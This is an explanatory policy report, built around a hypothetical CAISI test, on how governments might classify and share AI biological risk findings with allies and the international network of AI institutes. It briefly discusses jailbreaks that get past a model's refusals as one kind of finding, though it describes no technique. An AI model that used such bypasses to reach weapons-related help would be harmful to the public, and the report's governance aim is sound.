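# Sharing classified AI biological risk findings with allies and the international network of AI safety institutes

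## What an AI biological risk finding is, and who might receive it

An AI biological risk finding is a result about whether and how an AI system could help someone cause biological harm. It may be a test score, the result of an experiment with volunteers, a way to bypass a model's safeguards or an assessment of who might misuse the model. Companies, academics and government institutes produce such findings. A government that holds one may classify it, which means formally marking it as information whose disclosure would damage national security. It must then decide which other governments to tell. The finding matters to them because developers often release the same model in many countries at once.

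In a hypothetical case, a US developer plans to release a new model worldwide in six weeks and gives early access to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its testers find that volunteers with no training in biology complete a dangerous biological task far more often with the model than with the internet alone. They also find a way to make the model answer questions it should refuse, and the developer has no fix yet. No foreign government knows any of this, and US officials must decide whom to tell.

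CAISI has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing the most capable models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026). A finding could also start inside a company. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, notes that developers may voluntarily and informally brief a government on a new capability or on early results from their own tests.

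### The kinds of finding

The tests in this case, and the analysis that follows them, yield six kinds of finding.

| Kind of finding | What it contains in the hypothetical case | Who wants it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | The share of a set of biology questions that the model answers correctly | Ministers and other institutes, to compare the model with earlier ones |
| Uplift result | How much better novices did with the model than with the internet | Health and security ministries, to judge how much the model adds to the danger |
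| Test questions | The questions and their correct answers | Other institutes, to repeat the test |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools and settings that drew out the model's best performance | Other institutes, to avoid underrating the model |
| Safeguard bypass | The technique that got past the model's refusals | The developer, to repair it; other testers, to look for the same weakness elsewhere |
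| Threat assessment | Who could misuse the model, for what purpose and with what chance of success | Intelligence, defence and public health agencies, to direct their own work |

The aggregate score is the easiest part of a finding to share but the least informative. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better. A minister abroad who hears only the score cannot tell whether the second model is a real advance.

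An uplift result measures the danger more directly. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten governments' AI institutes define an uplift study as one that measures whether an AI system meaningfully improves a person's ability to carry out a task, relative to a status quo such as an internet search. The result still depends on who the volunteers were and how much practice they had with the model, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* includes participants' expertise and training among the details evaluators should publish.

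Elicitation matters because a capable model can look weak under default settings. Suppose Japan's institute tests the hypothetical model after release with simple prompts and finds nothing alarming. Japan and the United States would then have opposite results for the same model, and Japanese testers might need the US elicitation method to find out why.

The details that would help an allied tester most would also help an attacker. ISED warns that test sets on biological weapons may contain detailed questions and answers about how to make them, and a full account of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) would show attackers how to carry it out. For dangerous test sets, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the questions, and perhaps add invented examples, instead of sharing the real ones. A foreign government could then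 judge the quality of the test but could not repeat it.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts this material into three tiers by audience. High-level findings, including an overall risk level, can go to the public. Detailed methods, full threat models and close interpretation of the results go only to trusted networks, which may include government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private test sets stay with the parties who need them to make a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency. Once a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the risk level. A vulnerability may circulate more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The tiers are preliminary and do not bind governments. They come from the firms whose models are being tested, so they reflect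 what developers would accept.

Sources disagree on whether the ten institutes count as trusted. ISED lists them among the parties to whom an evaluator could securely send jailbreak results. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) opposes sharing a model's test results with the whole group by default before the model is released, but leaves open sharing them one to one with a trusted ally. Her main worries are that the institutes would lose AI companies' trust if the results leaked, and that the leak would help economic and geopolitical rivals. This disagreement applies to the hypothetical finding because the model is unreleased and the bypass still works.

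### Classified, sensitive and commercially confidential material

The basic US rules on classification come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Only officials named in the order or given written authority can make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the system's purpose as keeping "persons or foreign nations" from using government-held information to harm the country. Allies, like everyone else, therefore have no access by default.

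Under the US order *Access to Classified Information*, a government employee needs three things to see classified information: a favourable background investigation, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a demonstrated need to know. The investigation is the basis of what is usually called a clearance. The person who holds the information judges need-to-know separately, each time before passing anything on. An American naval officer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no need to know how a chatbot performs on virology questions. A Singaporean evaluator may have an excellent professional reason to see those results but no US clearance. Sharing information with foreign recipients also requires a foreign disclosure decision, in which an authorised official rules that a given government may receive it.

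Much of what testers withhold is sensitive but unclassified, meaning that it could cause harm if misused but no official has classified it on national security grounds. A civil institute's biological test questions can be in this category. The institute may be able to send them to a foreign colleague who has no clearance, after vetting the recipient and agreeing on safeguards. Labeling the questions "sensitive" does not make them classified, because the Obama administration limited classified status to three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), except where a statute provides otherwise.

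With commercially confidential material, the secret belongs to the company. This material includes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), its training data and sometimes its release date. Contracts and trade-secret law protect it. The order expressly forbids officials to classify a finding to spare a company embarrassment, but they have practical reasons to respect business secrets. Thurnherr argues that companies with no legal duty to share could stop giving information to an institute that mishandles it, and that the institute might not know what to ask for.

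A single document can contain all of this. The report on the hypothetical model might include a threat assessment based on intelligence, a set of dangerous test questions and a page about the model's design. Permission to share the threat assessment with the UK would not mean that the developer had agreed to share the design page.

### The Network

The ten institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which goes back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. They wrote that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, again "as appropriate". Germany and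 Italy signed but did not become founding members. Kenya had not signed but received a place that September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members, unchanged in July 2026, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations" and sets out plans for work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The testing work "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate".

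That phrase lets the member that holds the result decide whether to share it. The verbs around it are "plan" and "intend", and neither founding text requires any member to share, sets a deadline for a warning or describes a secure channel. CSIS cautioned before the first meeting that the institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. The Network's public documents since then have not added a duty, a deadline or a channel. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists "What information should be shared, and what should not?" among the members' unresolved questions. The Canadian post that followed mentions secure transmission but doesn't name a system for it. Some members may have private arrangements with one another, but the Network has announced none for classified material.

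The Network's public work has meanwhile moved towards the science of measurement. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on how to measure and evaluate AI. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gives a similar account. It lists CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and does not mention warning other members of a dangerous result.

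UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best practice document. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It leaves out uplift studies, safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, although members may take up other kinds of evaluation later. It would therefore help an official who held the hypothetical finding with the aggregate score and with elicitation, but very little with the two results that caused the alarm.

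### Civil institutes and security agencies

Governments normally exchange secrets through intelligence and defence agencies, whose staff hold clearances and work on protected systems. Most of the Network's members come from other parts of government. When CSIS surveyed them in 2024, the US institute belonged to a standards agency, the UK's to the science ministry and Japan's to an agency that promotes information technology. South Korea's was in a public research institute and Singapore's in a university centre. Australia takes part through its AI Safety Institute, and the country's industry department published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff in 2024, most of them technical experts. These experts are well placed to understand an elicitation method, but their jobs alone do not clear them to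 receive one that another government has classified.

The European Union's AI Office was the only body in CSIS's survey that also had a regulatory role. A US official who sends it a finding is therefore informing a body that may be able to act against the developer. That could be a reason to share the finding quickly, but it could also lead the developer to object.

In November 2024, the United States set up a taskforce that connects its civil testers with its security agencies. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce includes experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's fact sheet from that month, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Its remit covers chemical and biological security. A group of this kind could pass the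 hypothetical finding from CAISI to American intelligence officers within days. The Network has not announced a similar group to pass it to the other nine members.

Four of the Network's ten members, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with New Zealand, which is outside the Network. Their intelligence agencies have long-standing channels for sharing secrets. But a warning that reaches an agency in London or Canberra helps that country's AI institute only if someone passes it on and the institute has people cleared to read it.

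Other governments can also learn less from public sources than they once could, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported the change in November. Two former officials quoted there said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An ally that wants to know how a new American model performed on CAISI's biological tests now depends more on someone in Washington choosing to tell it.

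In the hypothetical case, that person has six weeks to decide who learns of the finding, how soon and in what detail. They could give UK AISI the elicitation method tomorrow and Kenya's officials a one-line risk level on release day. Or they could give all nine the score now and withhold the bypass until the developer fixes it.

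## Deciding which parts of a finding to classify

US officials who hold the hypothetical finding must decide what to classify before they decide whom to tell. CAISI can send an unclassified result to a foreign institute under whatever arrangement the two have made, but a classified result can go abroad only after a foreign disclosure decision. Officials can classify only parts of the report, since US rules require them to mark which portions are classified. For example, they could leave the score unclassified and classify the safeguard bypass as Secret.

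### The legal test

The Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 still governs decisions about what to classify. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system at the National Archives, confirmed this in August 2026. ISOO's director names the order as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's list of notices (2026) includes new guidance, dated 28 September, on a classification form.

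An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify, and the US government must own the information, control it or have had it produced. The information must also fall within a listed subject category and pass the damage test.

CAISI's testers have original classification authority only if someone has given it to them in writing. The White House's *Original Classification Authority* (2009), issued with the order, allowed the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services to classify information up to Secret. The Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence could classify up to Top Secret. A president can change these designations, and most of the officials on the list can delegate their authority to named subordinates or posts.

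Testers who believe a result needs classification but lack the authority to classify it must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that has that authority and an interest in the subject. That agency has 30 days to decide. In the hypothetical case, this would use up most of the six weeks before release, so Commerce would do well to settle before testing starts who can classify biological results.

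Staff need no special authority to carry an existing marking forward. If Energy Department scientists give CAISI Secret questions, anyone who copies or summarises them in the report must mark that passage Secret. Agencies also write classification guides, which list the elements of a subject that staff must classify and at what level. If a guide includes a cautious first decision about an AI biological risk finding, staff will apply it to similar findings for years.

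The subject categories for classification exclude very little in this field. They include "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction" and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. A separate category for intelligence sources and methods would cover much of a threat assessment. An official could also try to classify a safeguard bypass under the category for vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security.

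Officials may not classify basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This limit should protect work on how to calculate a confidence interval for a test score, or on how the wording of a question changes a model's answer. It would do little to protect an experiment on whether novices can complete a dangerous biological task, since the link to national security is the reason for running it.

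Most of the difficult judgement concerns damage, which the order defines as harm to national defence or foreign relations from unauthorised disclosure. A model may be extremely dangerous whether or not anyone reveals its test score, so officials who want to classify the score have to explain what further harm disclosing it would do. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify, they must leave the information unclassified, and if they doubt which level is right, they must choose the lower one.

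Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. A biological test set could qualify even if every answer came from a published paper. The choice of questions might show which obstacles experts think matter most to an attacker, and no single paper would show that.

### Results outside US control

If the developer had run the novice experiment with its own staff and money, the government could ask it to keep the result secret but could not classify the result at will. That would change if the developer had done the work under a government contract, because the order covers information produced "by or for" the United States.

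It is less clear whether the government can classify what a company shares in a voluntary briefing. Officials could argue that their notes and their copy of the results are under government control and can therefore be classified, but the company's own records would still belong to the company. Nuclear weapons are the exception in US law. The Atomic Energy Act restricts weapons design information because of its subject, and the government interprets the act as covering private work. There is no equivalent statute for biology.

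The developer might therefore be able to brief UK AISI on its own experiment even if US officials mark their account of it Secret, but it could not pass on intelligence it learned in a classified briefing from CAISI. An ally can thus learn some of the same facts from the developer, though this depends on the company's goodwill and any confidentiality terms it has accepted.

A US marking also does not bind an ally that reaches the same result independently. If UK AISI tested the model with its own questions and volunteers, British officials could decide whether to tell Japan or publish. A British test built on classified American questions, however, would be subject to American restrictions. Even if the British test were independent, CAISI's staff might be unable to confirm the result to their British colleagues. Under the order, even a leak of identical information does not automatically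 declassify the US version, and someone with authority would have to review it.

Results can become harder to share once the US government receives them. When a foreign government gives the United States information in confidence, US officials presume that disclosing it without authorisation would damage national security. They presume the same about results that the US government produces under a joint arrangement requiring confidentiality. If Japan's institute sent CAISI its test results in confidence, US officials could classify them without working out what harm a leak would do. Institutes that want to keep a result unclassified should agree at the start which parts, if any, they expect each other to hold in confidence.

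### The hypothetical finding, part by part

The table applies the damage test to the six parts of the hypothetical finding. The last column is a suggestion because no US agency has published a classification guide for such results.

| Part of the finding | Harm from disclosure | What allies lose without it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | Slight: it may help an attacker choose a model | A quick comparison with earlier models | Unclassified |
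| Uplift result | Slight for the overall result, greater for a breakdown showing where the model helped most | The main reason to act before release | Overall result unclassified; breakdown possibly Secret |
| Test questions | Serious if they contain expert weapons knowledge | The ability to repeat the test | Secret for those questions; others sensitive but unclassified |
| Elicitation method | Slight for general settings, serious for prompts that produce dangerous answers | A way to avoid false reassurance from a weak test | General method unclassified; dangerous prompts treated like the questions |
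| Safeguard bypass | Serious until the developer repairs it, usually much less afterwards | The chance to look for the same weakness in other models | Tightly held but unclassified during repair, with exceptions |
| Threat assessment | Serious if it exposes an intelligence source or shows a group that it is being watched | Knowledge of who might use the model, and how soon | Secret or Top Secret |

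The best argument for classifying test questions is that it can improve the test as well as reduce the risk of a leak. Testers cannot use questions drawn entirely from public sources to find out whether a model knows things that only weapons specialists know, and specialists may be unable to write better questions unless a classified system protects their work. The Biden administration accepted this reasoning for nuclear risks, and its plans for testing models included using restricted nuclear data and classified intelligence about threats.

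Intelligence about people who might misuse the model is the clearest case for secrecy. If the threat assessment includes a report that a particular group has been looking for biological expertise, publishing that report could alert the group and endanger a source. Allies need the warning, but they rarely need to know how the United States obtained it. Putting the warning and the sourcing in separate paragraphs with different markings makes it easier to write a tearline, a less sensitive version for a wider audience.

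A bypass is harder to handle because the people who most need the details work for the developer. If CAISI classifies the technique, it can share the details only through approved systems and only with engineers who have clearances and a need to know. Finding those engineers could leave the weakness unfixed for days or weeks. Officials would usually do better to leave the technique unclassified, send it to the company under strict handling rules and limit the number of people who see it. The case for classification is stronger when the technique works on many companies' models, has no available fix or draws on intelligence work.

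The order allows officials to end classification when a specified event occurs. For a bypass, a sensible event would be the developer repairing the weakness. If officials cannot choose an earlier date or event, the normal period is 10 years, which they can extend to 25. Ten years is a long time for a fact about one AI model, because the company might withdraw the model within two.

Classification also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. An outside biologist might notice that the task in the uplift study was easier than the testers thought. If the whole study is Secret, that biologist needs a clearance to read it. Few people have both a clearance and expertise in biology and AI evaluation, and fewer of them work outside the agencies that produced the result.

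In guidance from March 2026, ISOO (2026) bars agency staff, even those with clearances, from entering classified information into any AI system that is connected to the internet or to an environment not accredited for it. CAISI therefore could not put Secret questions to the hypothetical model through the developer's ordinary online service. It would need a copy on an accredited system, and possibly a new copy each time the developer changed the safeguards. The rule also covers controlled unclassified information, the formal US category for much sensitive material below the classified levels, so leaving the questions unclassified would ease the problem but not always remove it.

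The harm to partners is the hardest to measure. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a November 2025 discussion in which board members and ISOO's director considered how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence. The board exists to promote public access to records, so its concern is unsurprising, and the report gives no figures for delays to allies and no examples about AI. The problem still applies to AI findings, because a health ministry that does not know about the uplift result cannot question the developer or prepare before release day.

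Mistaken classification is also slow to correct. A CAISI scientist who thinks the uplift result should be open can challenge the marking and, if the agency refuses, appeal to an interagency panel, but an appeal is unlikely to help within six weeks. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

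These drawbacks are a good reason to classify narrowly. Under the order, officials should put classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable if it is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. For the hypothetical report, the main text could contain the score, the overall uplift result and a general account of the method. The addendum would hold the weapons-related questions and the intelligence. Most of the Network could then learn that the model is dangerous, but would not learn enough to repeat the most sensitive test.

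### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024, the Biden White House split AI model testing into unclassified and classified work. National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) put the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, including tests for biological and chemical risks. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risks.

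Biden also wanted classified tests for biology and chemistry, but those plans were at an earlier stage. He gave the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to prepare a roadmap for "future classified evaluations". The Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run the evaluations. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The deadlines fell in May and July 2025, after President Trump had taken office. The Energy Department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described its part in biological and chemical work as coordination across the government, a smaller role than it had on nuclear risks.

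The roadmap had to cover possible safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). This danger matters especially to foreign partners. A government that secretly studies how an AI model could help make a biological weapon may look, from abroad, like a government that wants the weapon. Classification can make such suspicions worse, because outsiders cannot inspect the work.

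NSM-25 also required US agencies that tested AI systems to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. The memorandum's section on testing did not name any foreign government or institute as a recipient, so an American official who wanted to share a biological result with Canada would have needed instructions from elsewhere.

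On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). NSPM-11 is mainly about how quickly the military and intelligence agencies can adopt AI. Its public text does not assign anyone to test whether AI models could help make biological or chemical weapons. The roadmap, the Energy Department's pilot and the 30-day rule for sharing results lost their basis in presidential policy.

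Some of that work may have continued. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, and it could contain a biological testing task. Agencies can also test models under their other legal powers, and NSPM-11 did not change anyone's authority to classify the results. In NSPM-11, Trump also asked the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence for standard testing methods within 120 days, but these seem meant mainly for AI systems the government itself will use. The White House ordered a classified benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409, three days before NSPM-11, but for cyber capabilities.

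Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. The Secretary of State must then develop a strategy to share the findings with allies and partners "as appropriate". A finding that a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon would fit this instruction well, but the hypothetical finding would not, because it concerns an American model. Yet allies might have more reason to worry about the American model if their own citizens were about to use it.

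### UK markings

The UK uses three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, under the Cabinet Office's Government Security Classifications Policy. It dropped its Confidential level in 2014. Official covers most government work, and staff add "Sensitive" to Official material that needs tighter control. CAISI might have to find one of a small number of authorised classifiers, but UK AISI would not, because the person who creates a UK document normally chooses its marking.

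If UK AISI had produced the hypothetical finding, its staff would probably mark the score Official and most of the test questions Official-Sensitive. They could mark parts containing weapons expertise or intelligence about particular groups Secret or above. The British and American systems are therefore most alike in how they treat the most dangerous material and differ more on moderately sensitive material. Official-Sensitive questions fall below Secret in the UK, but if UK AISI sent them to CAISI in confidence, they would count as foreign government information under the US order, and American officials could classify them.

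## How a classified finding is released to a foreign government

Suppose US officials classify only the hypothetical report's addendum, which contains the weapons-related test questions and the intelligence, as Secret. CAISI wants to share it with UK AISI before the model comes out. A CAISI scientist cannot simply send it to London, even though the UK is one of the closest US allies.

The release procedure has seven steps. Officials identify the agency that originated the information, find out which disclosure rules apply, and test the request against their criteria. They then check that the receiving government has promised to protect the information, mark the document to show which countries may have it, send it through an approved channel, and record the release. If several agencies contributed to the document, officials have to repeat the early steps for each contribution.

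### Which rules apply

U.S. rules for giving classified information to foreign governments depend on who produced the information and what it is about.

According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the National Disclosure Policy sets the national criteria, limits and procedures for releasing classified military information abroad. An interagency body, the National Disclosure Policy Committee, administers the policy and can grant exceptions. An internal CIA paper stresses that the committee's role is limited to military information. The Department of Defense's 1992 directive implementing the policy, *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations*, limits "classified military information" to information that the department produced, commissioned or controls. The policy would therefore cover biological test questions from an army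 laboratory but not questions that CAISI wrote on its own.

Intelligence Community Directive 403, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, covers intelligence, such as a CIA assessment of which groups might use the model. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in March 2013 and made it public in October 2015 (Aftergood, 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). It also applies to intelligence offices inside other departments, so it would cover a threat assessment by the Energy Department's intelligence office. It excludes military information and nuclear weapons data, which have their own rules.

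For other classified information, the department that produced it applies its own rules, and Executive Order 13526 sets a common minimum. An agency can give another agency's classified information to a foreign government if the originating agency consents, or if a statute, a presidential direction or the order's own rules allow it.

A finding by CAISI would normally be in this last group because CAISI is part of Commerce. According to the Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management*, only three officials in the department can make an original decision to classify information: the Secretary, the Director for Security and a deputy under secretary at the bureau that controls exports. None of them works at CAISI. The department's public guidance explains how to mark, challenge and declassify information but gives no procedure for releasing it abroad. Commerce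 may have an internal procedure. If it doesn't, officials would have to work one out during the six weeks before the model's release.

| Who produced the material | Main rules for foreign release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Executive Order 13526 and Commerce procedures | A Commerce official with authority over the information |
| Energy Department | The department's information security order, and the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear data | The responsible programme office |
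| Health department | Executive Order 13526 and the department's procedures | A health department official with authority over the information |
| Intelligence agency | Intelligence Community Directive 403 | The agency's head or a disclosure officer |
| Defense Department | National Disclosure Policy | A disclosure official in the originating organisation, or the committee for exceptions |

### The criteria for release

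The Defense Department gives the text of the National Disclosure Policy only to its disclosure officials, but its 1992 directive sets out the five criteria. Suppose a military laboratory wrote the weapons-related questions in the addendum. An official could release them to the UK only after concluding that all five of these statements were true:

- The release is consistent with US foreign policy and national security objectives concerning the UK.
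- It is consistent with US military and security objectives, and a leak would not create an unreasonable risk.
- The UK will give the questions substantially the same protection as the United States does.
- The United States will receive benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
- The release contains only what its purpose requires.

The UK would probably meet the first three without much argument. It could meet the fourth by having UK AISI run the questions on other models and send back the results. The fifth would affect what the package contains, because British testers would need the questions and answers but might not need the notes in which American specialists explained how a weapons programme could use each answer.

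The benefit criterion is harder to meet when the receiving country has little testing capacity. A warning to Kenya might protect Kenyans without producing any information for the United States. An American official could still argue that an outbreak abroad could spread to the United States, or that the warning would serve a diplomatic purpose, but a release to the UK would need much less explanation.

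A release that meets the criteria must also stay within the highest level of classified information that the policy allows for the receiving country. This limit can differ between categories of information. The directive lists eight categories, including military equipment, applied research and intelligence. None concerns AI testing, so officials would have to decide which category a set of biological questions belongs to. Only the committee, the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can approve an exception for a release that exceeds the country's limit or fails one of the criteria.

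The test for intelligence is looser. Under Directive 403, a release must be consistent with US policy and bring an "identifiable benefit", which need not equal the value of the information. The official must also judge that the recipient is likely to protect the intelligence and unlikely to use it against US interests. In exceptional cases, an agency can release intelligence to a government with inadequate safeguards if the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage from a leak. This exception could allow an agency to send a short warning to a country targeted by an identified group.

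The Energy Department uses a third test. *DOE O 471.6* (2011), since amended, requires officials to find that a release will bring a "net advantage" to US national security. Officials in different agencies could therefore reach different answers about the same country, even if they agreed on how dangerous the model was.

The Defense Department also tries to avoid raising false hopes. Its officials need authorisation before they propose anything to a foreign government that could lead to the release of classified military information, and they may not make even an implied commitment until they have it. Where practical, they must also remove references to documents that the recipient cannot have. British officials might therefore not know that the military laboratory's questions exist, and so not ask for them.

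### Agreement, channel and record

Once officials approve a release, the receiving government must accept conditions on how it handles the information. A general security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information, normally contains these conditions. Without one, the Defense Department can put the conditions in an agreement for a particular project.

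Some of the conditions would affect the Network directly. The recipient may not pass the information to another country without written permission from the US agency that originated it, and may not acknowledge having it. The UK coordinates the Network, so British officials could lead a discussion of the hypothetical model with nine other members without being able to say that they had received the addendum. The recipient must also use the information only for the agreed purpose, so if the UK received the questions for testing models, it would need further consent to use them as evidence against the developer.

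Anyone who reads the material needs a clearance from their own government and an official need to know. Before American officials disclose military information to foreign nationals, the foreign government must confirm in writing that the recipients are cleared and will follow US security requirements. An agreement between Washington and London would therefore not be enough if UK AISI's biologists lacked the right clearance.

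The information must travel through official government-to-government channels, or through others the two governments have expressly agreed on, and the recipient must be someone the foreign government has designated in writing. CAISI could not post the addendum on a shared drive for the Network or email it to a scientist it has worked with for years. The Energy Department can also send classified information electronically, but only between systems it has approved for that kind of material.

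Intelligence agencies distinguish between disclosure, which means showing material to a foreign recipient, and release, which means letting the recipient keep a copy. A British expert could read the threat assessment at an embassy and leave without it. Disclosure would reduce the risk of a leak but would work poorly for test questions, since UK AISI would need a copy to run the test.

Finally, officials record their decisions and any disclosures. The Defense Department enters both approvals and denials in a central system, and a denial must include a brief explanation. The Energy Department keeps receipts for documents and written records of oral disclosures. These records help when a similar request arrives. If an intelligence agency has already released one AI threat assessment to Australia, another agency can ask to see that decision before making its own.

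### Markings and originator control

The markings on a document show readers whether they can share it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars release to anyone who is not a US citizen or national. REL TO is followed by a list of the countries that may receive the document. A page marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR" may go to British recipients who are cleared and have an official reason to read it, but not to Australian recipients.

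A less common marking, RELIDO, lets a disclosure officer in another agency decide on foreign release without consulting the originator. Intelligence agencies treat material created since 28 June 2010 in the same way if it has no marking that controls foreign release. An authorised disclosure officer must therefore still approve release even when material is not marked NOFORN.

Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the government that produced it. US agencies apply a version of this rule among themselves, using the marking ORCON. If the CIA marks a paragraph ORCON, CAISI cannot send it to Canada without the CIA's consent. Recipients cannot remove an intelligence agency's markings without that agency's approval, even if they think the markings are wrong.

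Originator control can make governments more willing to share. The UK might not tell the United States about a group it was watching if American officials could pass the information to anyone they chose. The disadvantage is that every contributor gains a veto. Suppose the hypothetical addendum combined four kinds of material, and CAISI wanted to send all of it to Japan:

| Contribution | Whose consent CAISI needs |
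|---|---|
| CAISI's detailed uplift results | Commerce |
| Secret test questions by Energy Department scientists | The Energy Department |
| A CIA assessment of who might misuse the model | The CIA, unless its markings already allow release to Japan |
| A British report about a particular group | The British government, in writing |

If CAISI included a page about the model's design, it might also need the developer's consent. The Defense Department's rules, for example, bar the release of a company's proprietary information without the owner's permission unless legislation allows it. If any of these owners refused, CAISI could not send Japan the complete document, but it could still send the parts the others had approved.

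For this reason, Directive 403 tells intelligence agencies to separate releasable material from the rest where feasible. They can put the releasable material in a tearline, mark each paragraph separately or move the restricted parts to an annex. This is much easier while the sources are still separate. If one paragraph mixes the British report with a CIA source, someone may have to rewrite it and ask both owners to approve the new wording.

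When a document combines a foreign government's information with classified US information, the Energy Department's order bars the department from returning it to that government unless an international agreement allows sharing of the US material. British intelligence included in the American addendum could therefore become unavailable to Britain in that form.

### Nuclear secrets and a possible law for biology

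Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter system. Restricted Data is a legal category whose definition, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), covers all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act makes this data secret from its creation, without an official having to apply the damage test, and it stays secret unless officials remove it from the category.

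U.S. law prohibits exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except through the routes in one section of the Atomic Energy Act. The two governments need an agreement for cooperation under the act as well as a general security agreement, and the route they use limits what they can share.

The US Code provides four main routes for sharing classified nuclear information with other countries. The first covers civil subjects such as reactors and health and safety, and excludes weapons design. The second allows the Defense Department to share what an ally needs to plan its defence, train personnel, assess enemies and develop compatible delivery systems. The third allows exchanges about nuclear weapons, but only with a nation that has already made "substantial progress" in developing them. The fourth, which Congress added in 1994, covers work such as accounting for fissile material and verifying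 treaties. For the second and third routes, the president must find that sharing will promote US defence and security without unreasonable risk, and the partner must be contributing materially to mutual defence.

These routes took years to develop. British scientists had helped to build the wartime atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely ended the exchange of information. In 1951, *Public Law 235* allowed the United States to share some restricted data with other nations, subject to a presidential determination. Congress passed a broader act in 1954 but still barred the Defense Department from sharing important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components. It lifted that bar on 2 July 1958 and added the route for exchanges about weapons. The next day, the UK and the United States signed their Mutual Defence Agreement, which became the basis for their nuclear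 weapons cooperation.

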